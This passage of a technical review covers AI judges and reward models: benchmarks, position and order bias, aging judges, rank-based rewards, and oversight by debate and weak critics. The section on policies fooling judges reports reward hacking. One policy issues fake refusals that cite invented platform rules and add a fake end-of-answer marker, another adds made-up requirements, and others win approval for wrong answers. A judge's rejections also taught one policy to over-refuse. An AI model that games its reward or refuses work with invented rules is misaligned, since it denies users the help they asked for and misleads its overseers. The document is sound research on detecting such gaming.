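Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the agents being nearly equal and to the limits of the reference, not to weak judges. That is probably part of the explanation, since most of the success rates had standard errors of 3 or 4 points and the reference must have some close pairs in the wrong order. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judges from different companies, both ranked the same three OpenAI agents in the top three, while those agents came third, seventh and ninth by success rate. A shared preference for some quality other than success would explain this better than noise.

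It would also explain why averaging four judges left the error rate unchanged at 31%. Abstaining worked better. When the main judge skipped pairs whose score difference was within its sampling noise, it ranked only a third to a half of the close pairs, but its error rate on those was 15%.

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of metric. Three people also rated 150 of the conversations for customer satisfaction, and the ratings of two AI judges correlated well with theirs (0.85 and 0.83). Yet 57.5% of the conversations that the people found satisfying had failed the customer's task, which is about the same as the failure rate in the whole sample. A judge validated against those ratings would look excellent, but its scores would not show whether the customer's task had succeeded.

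### Benchmarks that test selection

Two public benchmarks from 2025 test whether an evaluator can find the best of several answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,200 prompts from real users, answers from 14 models, and GPT-4's ratings as labels. Each item in its best-answer test has one winner and at least two losers, and the evaluator passes the item only if it ranks the winner above every loser.

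Accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower on selection than on pairs. This is unsurprising, because if its errors were independent, an evaluator that is right on 82% of pairs would rank the best answer above two worse ones 67% of the time and above three worse ones 55% of the time. The drop varied between evaluators. Eurus-RM-7b and GPT-4o were almost level on pairs for helpfulness (81.8% and 81.5%), but Eurus was four points ahead on selection (67.9% and 63.9%). Zhou and colleagues then used the scoring models to choose among five new answers on other benchmarks, and scores on the selection test generally predicted the results better than scores on the pairwise test did.

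*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives evaluators one right and three wrong answers for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, pairwise RewardBench. One part of the test covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The evaluator must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Few other tests check whether the size of the gap between scores is meaningful.

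| Evaluator | Overall | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |

These are the latest scores the benchmark's developers have published. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and newer versions would probably do better.

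The top models on the two benchmarks do not show which loss is best, because they also differ in age, size and base model. Starling-RM-34B, which scored highest on RMB, was trained to fit whole rankings. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 was trained with a plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million carefully selected pairs, according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. The Skywork result does show that a model trained with a pairwise loss can do well at finding the best of four answers if the data are good enough.

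### What predicts the result of policy training

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against both main uses of a scoring model. To test selection, they had 113 scoring models each choose among 16 answers on seven other tests. Scores on the benchmark correlated with the selection results at 0.87.

Policy training gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 scoring models. Very weak scoring models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the policy. These had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, or on different prompts from those in the PPO run. They recommend applying a leading scoring model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished scoring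 model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether evaluators can follow individual users' preferences, provides weaker evidence. Its rankings of evaluators had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with selection results and 0.37 with PPO results, better than two rival benchmarks but still low. If only six evaluators were ranked, which is consistent with all the published correlations, a correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The same comparison gives NDCG values of 0.92 and 0.93, but NDCG can be well above zero even when rankings barely correlate. One rival benchmark had an NDCG of 0.66 with a correlation of 0.03.

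Top-choice accuracy is a good guide to best-of-N selection, but no static benchmark has been shown to predict which of two decent scoring models will train the better policy. The most sensible things to check are within-prompt agreement and score spread on the policy's own answers, because the optimiser uses both. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which score spread affected training independently of accuracy.

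### Position effects in pairs

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets and found an extreme case of position bias. When a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model saw the same pair of answers in both orders, it chose whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time.

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes the unfair advantage an answer gets from its position, but it also makes the judge look less able to recognise quality than it is. Suppose a judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, but without this bias would prefer a certain better answer 73% of the time. With the bias, it prefers that answer 96% of the time when the answer comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, well below the 73% it would show without the bias.

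For answers of nearly equal quality, Liu and colleagues proved that the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality shrinks by the factor

$$1 - D^2$$

where $D$ is the probability of choosing the first of two equal answers minus the probability of choosing the second. In the example, $D$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. Across 15 real judges, the measured loss of sensitivity followed this prediction closely.

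They solve this by adding a position term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the margin depends on both the quality difference and which answer came first. The full method also adjusts for length and for judges favouring their own model family. The position term lowered the prediction loss on held-out verdicts by 14–23%. It also changed the top model in the judges' MT-Bench ranking from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first.

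The correction matters most when a developer weights or drops judges by their estimated sensitivity. On three of the four datasets, it changed which three judges ranked last. But it cannot help a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the answers. In the held-out test, the DeepSeek model's sensitivity was still zero after the correction.

### Order and batch effects in lists

When a judge scores many items in one call, each verdict can depend on the ones before it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar contrast, with verdicts affected by those up to three items earlier. All three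 models were also stricter in some batches than in others.

Shuffling the items and averaging each one's verdicts works for finding the best item if it is far enough ahead of the second-best. With a small set, it can help slightly to use a balanced design, in which each item appears equally often in every position and equally often right after every other item. In simulations with six items, this raised the chance of finding the best one by about two percentage points for a judge with strong position effects, and not at all for a judge with weak ones.

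Averaging can mislead an analyst comparing two groups, such as the outputs of two methods, because the sigmoid is curved. Suppose every item in one group has log-odds of acceptance of 1, while half of the other group has −1 and half has 3. Both groups have average log-odds of 1, but their acceptance rates are 73% and 61%. Adding batches only makes the analyst more confident of the difference. In one of Li and Ding's simulations with equal average quality, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. Fitting a model with terms for item quality, the previous verdict and the batch largely fixed this.

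Whether the difference is an error depends on how quality is measured. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average log-odds. But a developer who wants to know which method produces more acceptable outputs should compare acceptance rates, and by that measure the difference between 73% and 61% is real.

### How judges age

A test result also goes out of date, because the models that produce the answers improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with competition mathematics problems. The judges were trained on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and tested on answers from newer ones, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one in both orders of presentation.

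Across three base models and three training methods, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' answers. Part of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But training new judges on the newer answers raised accuracy on the same test by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was at least part of the problem. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers gave most or all of this gain for two of the three base models. The judges trained on newer answers were still nearly as good on the older ones, and sometimes better.

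New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions absent from their training data than on new answers to questions they had trained on, by up to 10.2 points. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate accuracy even if all the answers are new. The generators in this study were all released in 2024 or early 2025 and were fairly close in ability, so Singh and colleagues' figures may understate how quickly a judge loses accuracy when the models it scores improve faster.

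### A short test procedure

1. Collect a few hundred prompts that the evaluator has not seen in training. Sample the candidate answers from the policy it will score, with the same N as in use. With 400 prompts, the standard error of top-choice accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.
2. Label the answers for the real goal, with automatic checks where possible. If the evaluator will have to reject bad work, include sets in which no answer is acceptable.
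3. Run the evaluator in the format it will have in use. Show pairs in both orders and lists in several random orders, and count how often the verdict changes.
4. Compute top-choice accuracy, the share of the possible gain captured, within-prompt correlation, tie rate and score spread. Calculate error bars by resampling whole prompts. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals that treated verdicts on the same prompt as independent contained the true value only about 83% of the time.
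5. Report close and wide quality gaps separately, and leave out deliberately bad answers unless the policy really produces them.
6. If the scores will train a policy, do a short training run and assess the result with something other than the evaluator.
7. Repeat the test whenever the policy, the evaluator or the kind of prompt changes.

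## Using the scores to train another model

Only the order of an evaluator's scores matters when it picks one answer from several. If the scores are used to train a policy, the optimiser also responds to the gaps between them, and thousands of updates can turn a small, consistent scoring error into a regular pattern in the policy's outputs.

### Standardising the scores

Group-based training normally standardises the scores of a policy's outputs into advantages, using the same formula as for judges. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. Standardising therefore removes the arbitrary level and scale that comparison training leaves in the scores, and keeps only their order and relative spacing.

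Suppose a group contains one explanation from each of the five tiers in Bailleux and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the scores from their regression and ListNet models and the advantages those scores would produce.

| | Gold | Good | Fair | Poor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression score | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Regression advantage | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
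| ListNet score | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| ListNet advantage | +1.4 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The ListNet scores cover a range 26 times as wide, but the two sets of advantages have about the same spread. Standardising would have hidden most of the score compression that seemed so harmful in those PPO experiments.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise, because it multiplies every difference by 86 for the regression scores and by 3.6 for the ListNet scores. If the good explanation's score came out 0.02 too low, its advantage would drop from +1.0 to −0.4 with regression, but only from +0.70 to +0.64 with ListNet. No rescaling can separate the gold explanation from the good one when their scores are tied.

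An accurate evaluator has the same problem when all the answers in a group are about equally good. Most of the spread in their scores is then noise, and dividing by that spread turns the noise into advantages of normal size. A trainer can subtract the average without dividing, as Raj and colleagues did when training their judge. Prompts with wide score gaps then have more influence than others.

### Spread and learning speed

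Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the spread of the scores affects learning speed. Their measure, reward variance, is half the average squared margin between two answers that the policy samples for the same prompt:

$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(s(y) - s(y'))^2\right]$$

The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the variance of the reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound also applies to the time needed to raise the true quality of the answers.

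A scoring model can rank every answer correctly and still have this problem if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Conversely, a model that orders nearly all pairs wrongly can train a policy quickly if it scores one good answer much higher than everything else and the policy already writes that answer often enough. This result assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, but it suggests that a top-choice loss can neglect the order of weak answers without slowing policy training.

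Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used an existing scoring model as the true reward. They trained other scoring models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from elsewhere. They also made a version of the true reward with smaller gaps between answers but the same ranking. All the scores were on the same overall scale, so the variances below show how well each model separated this policy's answers.

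| Source of the reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate scoring models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned scoring model improved the policy more than the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

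After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy (over both kinds of answer) had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures seem to rest on only six scoring models, and much of the negative correlation comes from the squeezed reward, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance.

High variance makes a policy learn faster to produce whatever outputs score highly. In a second experiment with public scoring models, one model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised the scores it gave by the most. But it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match. Which scoring model worked best also depended on the policy. This may help explain why some top models on RewardBench 2 barely improved a policy built from a different base model.

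Most of these runs used an optimiser that subtracts an average from the scores but does not divide by their standard deviation. Dividing would cancel out any uniform shrinking of the scores, so variance should matter less in training that standardises them. Yet Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which does standardise scores. A likely reason is that standardising cannot remove noise or break ties.

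### Rewards from ranks alone

If the spacing of the scores is unreliable, a trainer can discard it. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, gave the best of G answers an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the rest evenly spaced between them:

$$\hat{A}_i = 2 - \frac{4(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

The scoring model still scores each answer once, so the method needs no extra compute. For five answers, the advantages are always +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. ListNet's scores in the table above are already evenly spaced, so using ranks would only make the advantages larger.

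Using ranks makes a bigger difference when one answer is much worse than the others. If the scores are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.05, standardising gives about +0.5 to each of the first four and −2.0 to the last. Ranks give the fourth answer −1, although it scored almost as well as the first. Spreading out the top four this way is useful if the small gaps between their scores reflect real differences, and harmful if they are noise.

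Choi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary standardising on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 judged the outputs. At equal numbers of training steps, the largest rank-trained policy won 52–61% of comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat. It also reached the other policy's best validation score in about half as many steps.

Part of the faster progress may come from larger updates. The mean squared advantage is 1 after standardising, but with ranks it is

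$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.7 for the groups of eight used here. Larger advantages also weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the penalty stays the same size. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio themselves and connect it with the faster drift they observed. Rescaling the ranks to a mean square of 1 would give a cleaner comparison.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

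A judge that compares answers does not score each one, so the trainer has to calculate a reward from the comparisons. The simplest choice is the win rate, the share of the other answers in the group that an answer beats. If the judge is consistent, the best of eight answers wins all 7 of its comparisons, the next wins 6, and so on down to 0. These rewards are evenly spaced and carry the same information as a rank, so the best answer gets the same reward whether it was slightly or vastly better than the others.

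Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judge calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a way to avoid most of these calls. For each prompt, the trainer keeps a short list of earlier answers, ordered from worst to best. The judge reads this list and places each new answer in one of the gaps. If several new answers fall into the same gap, the judge ranks them in one more call. The trainer then adds some of the new answers to the list, so the scale extends upwards as the policy improves.

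The table compares this method with others that the same researchers reimplemented. Every method used the same judge and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with groups of eight. Calls are per group, tokens are the judge's total over training, and the last column averages four tests of open-ended writing and chat.

| Method | Calls | Judge tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each answer | 8 | 25 | 53.1 |
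| Ordered list of earlier answers (RankBuffer) | About 9 | 89 | 57.3 |
| Three knockout tournaments (Tournament-GRPO) | 21 | 157 | 56.8 |
| All pairs, converted to ranks | 28 | 188 | 56.4 |
| All pairs (RRC-SCR) | 28 | 201 | 57.7 |
| Seeded knockout, both orders (ArenaRL) | 28 | 155 | 57.5 |
| Each answer against seven fixed answers (RRC-AGR) | 56 | Unclear | 51.6 |

(The paper lists the same token total for RRC-AGR as for RRC-SCR, despite twice as many calls, which is probably a slip.)

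RankBuffer makes barely more calls than separate scoring but uses 3.5 times as many tokens, because the judge rereads the stored answers each time. It still uses less than half as many tokens as RRC-SCR. The two methods that compare all pairs differ by 1.3 points, so smaller gaps between the other methods are little evidence of a real difference.

RRC-AGR used the most calls but scored below separate scoring, possibly because a fixed set of reference answers stops separating the policy's answers once most of them beat the references. Evidence from RankBuffer is mixed. Freezing its list after the first pass lowered the average score from 57.3 to 55.0, but when the list began with the policy's own answers, freezing it raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5.

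A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the model that supplied the training rewards also judged all four tests. A policy that had learned to exploit this model's biases would score well in both training and testing, so the results are better evidence of the resources each method uses than of the quality of its answers.

### Verdicts that form a cycle

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 5–9% of groups of four answers from RewardBench 2. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that decided every pair by coin toss would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of such groups.

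Cycles in a judge's preferences can give better and worse answers the same win rate. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, and a judge gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the policy gets no signal that A is better than B or that C is better than D. Liu and colleagues look for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts and delete the verdicts that conflict with it. In this example, they would delete the preference for D over A. The reward is each answer's remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which gives A, B, C and D rewards of +2, +1, −1 and −2.

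Finding the best order can take a very long time for large groups, so the method uses a shortcut that repeatedly picks the answer with the best balance of wins and losses. In this example, A and B start with the same balance, and the shortcut finds the right repair only if it picks A first. In a cycle of just three answers, deleting any one of the three verdicts gives a consistent order, so the method has no evidence for the order it chooses.

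The method still needs all 28 comparisons for a group of eight, but the repair adds no judge calls. Liu and colleagues compared it with four other kinds of reward, using the same judge and training prompts for each. The table shows the results on Arena-Hard for a 14-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and five runs per method.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 |
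| Separate scores | 48.4 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.4 |
| Win rate | 51.6 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 |
| Win rate after repairing cycles | 52.9 |

Scores varied by about one point between runs, so the 1.3-point gain from repairing cycles could be chance. The 3.2-point advantage of win rates over separate scores is more reliable, and here a different model judged the test. However, separate scores did better than win rates on the first turn of MT-Bench (7.93 against 7.58).

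A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. When Liu and colleagues varied the judge's instructions, the version with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was also the least accurate (76.8%), because it declared more ties. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would produce no cycles. Repairing cycles can remove random errors but not a consistent bias, which a policy can exploit.

### Policies that fool the judge

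*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges remain reliable over long training. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the ground truth and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score directly, while others first learned to copy the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the large model to score the results.

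Policies easily exploited the judges that gave scores without reasoning. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but even one with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model and detailed marking criteria written by the large model also failed to prevent it.

A static test would not have revealed the difference. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the large model more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained with the reasoning judge kept earning higher scores from the large model.

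At least one of those policies got its scores by deception. When a user asked a Llama policy for 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, saying that platform rules did not allow it to write essays. It then added a fake end-of-answer marker, praised its own refusal and invented a rule that banned this exact request. The researchers read about 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The trick still worked after the large model's instructions were rewritten to warn against it.

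The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which, like gpt-oss-120b, comes from OpenAI. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The reasoning judge had probably copied the large model so well that it shared its weaknesses. Reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning, without copying the large model's reasoning, did no better than judges without reasoning.

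Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with judges that compared pairs, using win rates within each group as the reward. Training took about six times as long on the same hardware. The outcome was similar. The policy gamed the judge that wrote no reasoning and scored well with the reasoning judge through deception.

One of the policy's new tricks was to add made-up requirements, which its own answer met, to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real, which put the rival answer at a disadvantage. This attack works only when the judge reads a rival answer. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts the policy scored 86.2%, almost level with OpenAI's o3, compared with 39.1% for the policy trained with separate scores. The pairwise judge was twice as large, and Arena-Hard itself uses comparisons, so the gap doesn't prove that comparing answers makes gaming worse.

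Win rates can also hide the problem, because the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good or bad the answers become. The training reward therefore shows no trend, and developers need to compare the policy with a fixed outside model, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

### Judges without an answer key

When questions have known answers, we can measure the gap between a judge's approval and correctness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, suppressed Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning and trained them on school mathematics against judges that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were correct. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers, and a strict panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them. Training against the panel did not solve the problem.

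Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks, which is easier to fake than correctness. A reward "de-anchored" from the shown answer kept false acceptances at zero throughout training. The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the policy's error rate, so it can be largest where the policy is usually wrong.

Rejecting good answers can do wider damage than accepting bad ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that one question. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the policy learned to refuse 98% of new questions of that kind. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal this damage.

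In these experiments, the judge's knowledge added little. Rewarding the policy for giving the answer that most of its own samples gave before training produced as much reward as using the answer key, and it did not cause the refusals. This approach needs questions with short answers that a program can match, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or advice.

### Whether ranking resists gaming

Replacing scores with ranks limits how much a policy gains from a single inflated score. If one answer in a group of eight uses a trick that earns a huge score, and the other seven score about the same, standardising the scores gives that answer an advantage of +2.65. Ranks rescaled to the same standard deviation give it +1.53. The policy should therefore adopt the trick more slowly, but it will still adopt it, because an answer that uses the trick ranks first every time.

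The experiments don't show that any form of ranking prevents gaming. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiment, which used one policy and one size of judge, and had no matched run with separate scores. Yang and colleagues' joint scoring model avoided the collapses seen in two of the four runs with separate scores, but its training settings were different. Few controlled studies examine pairwise, listwise and top-choice losses under long policy training. Such a study would need to train the judges on the same labels, run each policy well past its peak, and measure true quality without using another AI judge.

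Until there is better evidence, the choice of ranking method is a weak defence compared with reading the policy's outputs. Reading a hundred of them exposed the fake refusals that both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 had misjudged.

Automatic checks also help if they cover every answer. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), checking whether each answer was valid code showed that invalid answers rose from 0.42% for the base model to 66.90% for a trained one. A judge's scores for the two models differed by 16 points when each had one attempt per question, but by only 0.7 points when each had 128 attempts and needed only one approved answer.

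## Overseeing work that people cannot fully check

AI systems now produce some work, such as long proofs, large programs and research plans, that takes experts longer to check than it took the systems to write. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such work without checking all of it by hand. Most proposals let AI systems do part of the checking, for example by labelling answers, criticising them for a judge, or helping a person look for mistakes.

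The theory behind ranking losses assumes that labellers err at random, mostly on answers of similar quality. That assumption often fails in oversight. A judge weaker than the policy may miss the same subtle mistake every time, and a judge built from a related model may accept the policy's mistakes because it would make them too.

Human labellers make systematic errors as well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with help from a GPT-4 model that scored 75% on its own. The participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

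### Errors that more labels do not remove

Suppose labellers choose the better answer 70% of the time on four pairs in five. On the remaining pairs, a shared weakness misleads them, and they are right only 30% of the time. Majority votes then have the following accuracy:

| Labels per pair | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
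| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises with more labels per pair but can never exceed 80%, because the majority becomes more reliably wrong on misleading pairs. An evaluator trained on one label for each of many similar pairs has the same problem, because it learns whatever the labels have in common, including errors.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, built this kind of error into a simulation of research fields that rely on the same AI tools. Each study's estimate is the true effect plus a shared bias and an individual error. Averaging over many studies leaves the shared bias untouched. It also removes only part of the individual errors if these are correlated. For n labels whose errors have variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

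$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 labels are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of labels is worth more than five.

### One bias in different kinds of label

The form of the label affects how a bias spreads. Suppose one of the answers A, B, C and D, each equally likely, sounds much more confident than the others. A labeller always ranks the confident answer first and ranks the other three correctly.

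| Confident answer | Labeller's order | Wrong pairs in the full order | Wrong pairs implied by the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| B | B, A, C, D | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| C | C, A, B, D | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| D | D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

The bias makes up to three pairs in the full order wrong, but the three comparisons among the other answers are correct. On average, a quarter of the pairs in the full order are wrong, the same share as for single pairs chosen at random. The top choice implies only pairs that include the winner, and on average half of those are wrong. It carries no information about quality here, because the confident answer is as likely to be D as A.

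If C is the confident answer and all four scores start equal, the top-choice loss and the Plackett-Luce loss raise C's score by the same amount. Plackett-Luce also raises A's score and lowers D's, while the top-choice loss lowers both equally.

The extra information in a full order does not improve best-of-four selection, because an evaluator trained on either kind of label will choose the confident answer. Its choices will be no better on average than random ones. The full order becomes useful if the developer notices the bias and subtracts the effect of confident wording, much as *OSCAR* does for position. The evaluator can then rank answers by quality, which an evaluator trained only on these top choices has not learned to do. Full orders would also help if the policy learned to sound equally confident in every answer, because confidence would no longer distinguish them.

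A labeller might rank four answers by how confident they sound. Every pair in the ranking would then reflect that bias, and a model would learn it faster from longer rankings. Checking whether labellers agree would not reveal a bias they share.

### Debate as a source of labels

Giving a weak judge an opposing argument can improve its labels. In a debate, AI systems argue in front of a judge, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate produces more accurate labels for answers from a stronger model.

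In one version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution. The same model, acting as critic, accepts or rejects the solution, and the two sides argue their positions. A weaker judge reads the exchange and labels the solution right or wrong. In consultancy, the judge reads the solution and the proposer's defence of it, with no critic. In answer-only judging, the judge reads only the problem and the solution. No model has to argue against its own assessment of the solution.

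The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. The table shows gains in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy | Critic's opening compared with answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
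| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | +18.5 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a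 developer can measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before using debate.

Further runs with the larger Qwen model as proposer and critic show where the gain came from. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 on the programming problems.

| What the judge read | Original judge | Original judge, simpler instructions | Judge as large as the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
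| Solution and defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The whole gain comes from the critic's opening, so the later speeches use more compute without improving the labels. With a critic, the result also hardly depends on the judge. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict as the label would have worked about as well. A separate judge is useful mainly as a safeguard against a dishonest critic, which these experiments did not test.

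The critic also shares the proposer's blind spots, since they are the same model. It mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions. Adding a second consultant, who defends an independent solution, did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems. With the smallest judge, it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a policy on them, so the effect of using debate as a reward is still unknown. They consider false acceptances the more important error because these reward flawed reasoning, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. But Yue and Vance found that rejecting a few correct answers can teach a policy to refuse nearly every question of a certain kind. Long training runs have shown that a policy can also learn to game a judge.

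Debate labels could complement a ranking objective because they record whether a solution was accepted or rejected, while comparisons record only which solution was preferred. A developer could use debate to decide which answers are acceptable and comparisons to rank those answers.

### Critics weaker than the policy

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the weak model a less demanding task than labelling or ranking. The weak model criticises an answer written by the strong model, which then revises it. The strong model may ignore a bad criticism, whereas a weak labeller's mistake goes directly into the loss.

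They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model and a critic about a quarter of its size. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. In the last three rows, all four answers were revised using only one of the four critiques.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| Written for each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
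| Chosen at random | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| Chosen because it had fixed a wrong answer | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Chosen because it had spoiled a right answer | 68.2% | 81.6% |

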